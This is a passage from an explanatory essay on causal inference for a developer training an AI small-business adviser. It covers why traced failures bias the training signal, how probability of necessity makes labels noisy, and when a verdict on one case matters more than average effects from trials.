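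Successes also go untraced, because an owner whose shop survived thanks to the advice probably never finds out that it helped, while one whose shop failed may complain. Suppose advice to borrow causes 10 of every 1,000 shops to close and saves 30. A developer who learns only from traced failures would train the adviser to stop recommending loans, and 20 more shops in every 1,000 would close.

Many of the labels will also be wrong. If the developer labels every closure after the discount advice as a failure of that advice, and the probability of necessity is one third, two thirds of the labels will be on closures that would have happened anyway.

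The developer can reduce the first bias by choosing shops at random, including shops that are still open, and investigating each equally thoroughly. This won't reveal a harm that can't be detected in any individual shop. The slow loss of regular customers might show up only as a difference in closures between advised shops and a holdout group, which gives an average effect but doesn't identify which shops were harmed.

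### When training needs a verdict on one case

For advice that the adviser gives often, training doesn't need such a list. In all three columns of the earlier table, withdrawing the discount advice keeps 10 more shops open in every 100. The developer should therefore make the same choice whether the advice closed 10 shops and saved none, or closed 30 and saved 20, unless it can tell in advance which shops the advice would close and which it would save. If it can, perhaps from their cash balances, it needs the average effect for each kind of shop. Compensation does depend on the verdict for each shop, because the developer would owe something to 10 owners if the advice closed 10 shops and to 30 if it closed 30.

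Perfect verdicts on individual cases would still be useful for training. They would remove the noise that makes average effects so hard to measure, and the adviser could learn from a few hundred shops what now takes many thousands. But the available verdicts are ranges, such as one third to one, and replacing a range with a confident guess adds an error that more cases won't remove.

Individual cases matter most when the harm is rare or severe. Few developers can run a trial large enough to detect a rare harm such as the lost homes in the earlier example. A developer also shouldn't wait for a trial after finding that its adviser wrongly told an owner that a loan wasn't secured on the family home. The log and the loan agreement show that the statement was false, so the developer can correct the mistake without knowing whether the owner would have lost the home anyway.

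Many serious cases won't contain such a clear mistake. If an owner lost a home after advice to borrow that seemed sensible at the time, training the adviser against that advice could do more harm than good. The developer can instead check whether similar owners got similar advice and what happened to them. If there are enough similar owners, it can give a randomly chosen group a safer version of the advice and measure the average effect. If there are only three, it has to decide how cautious to be without knowing whether the advice caused the loss.
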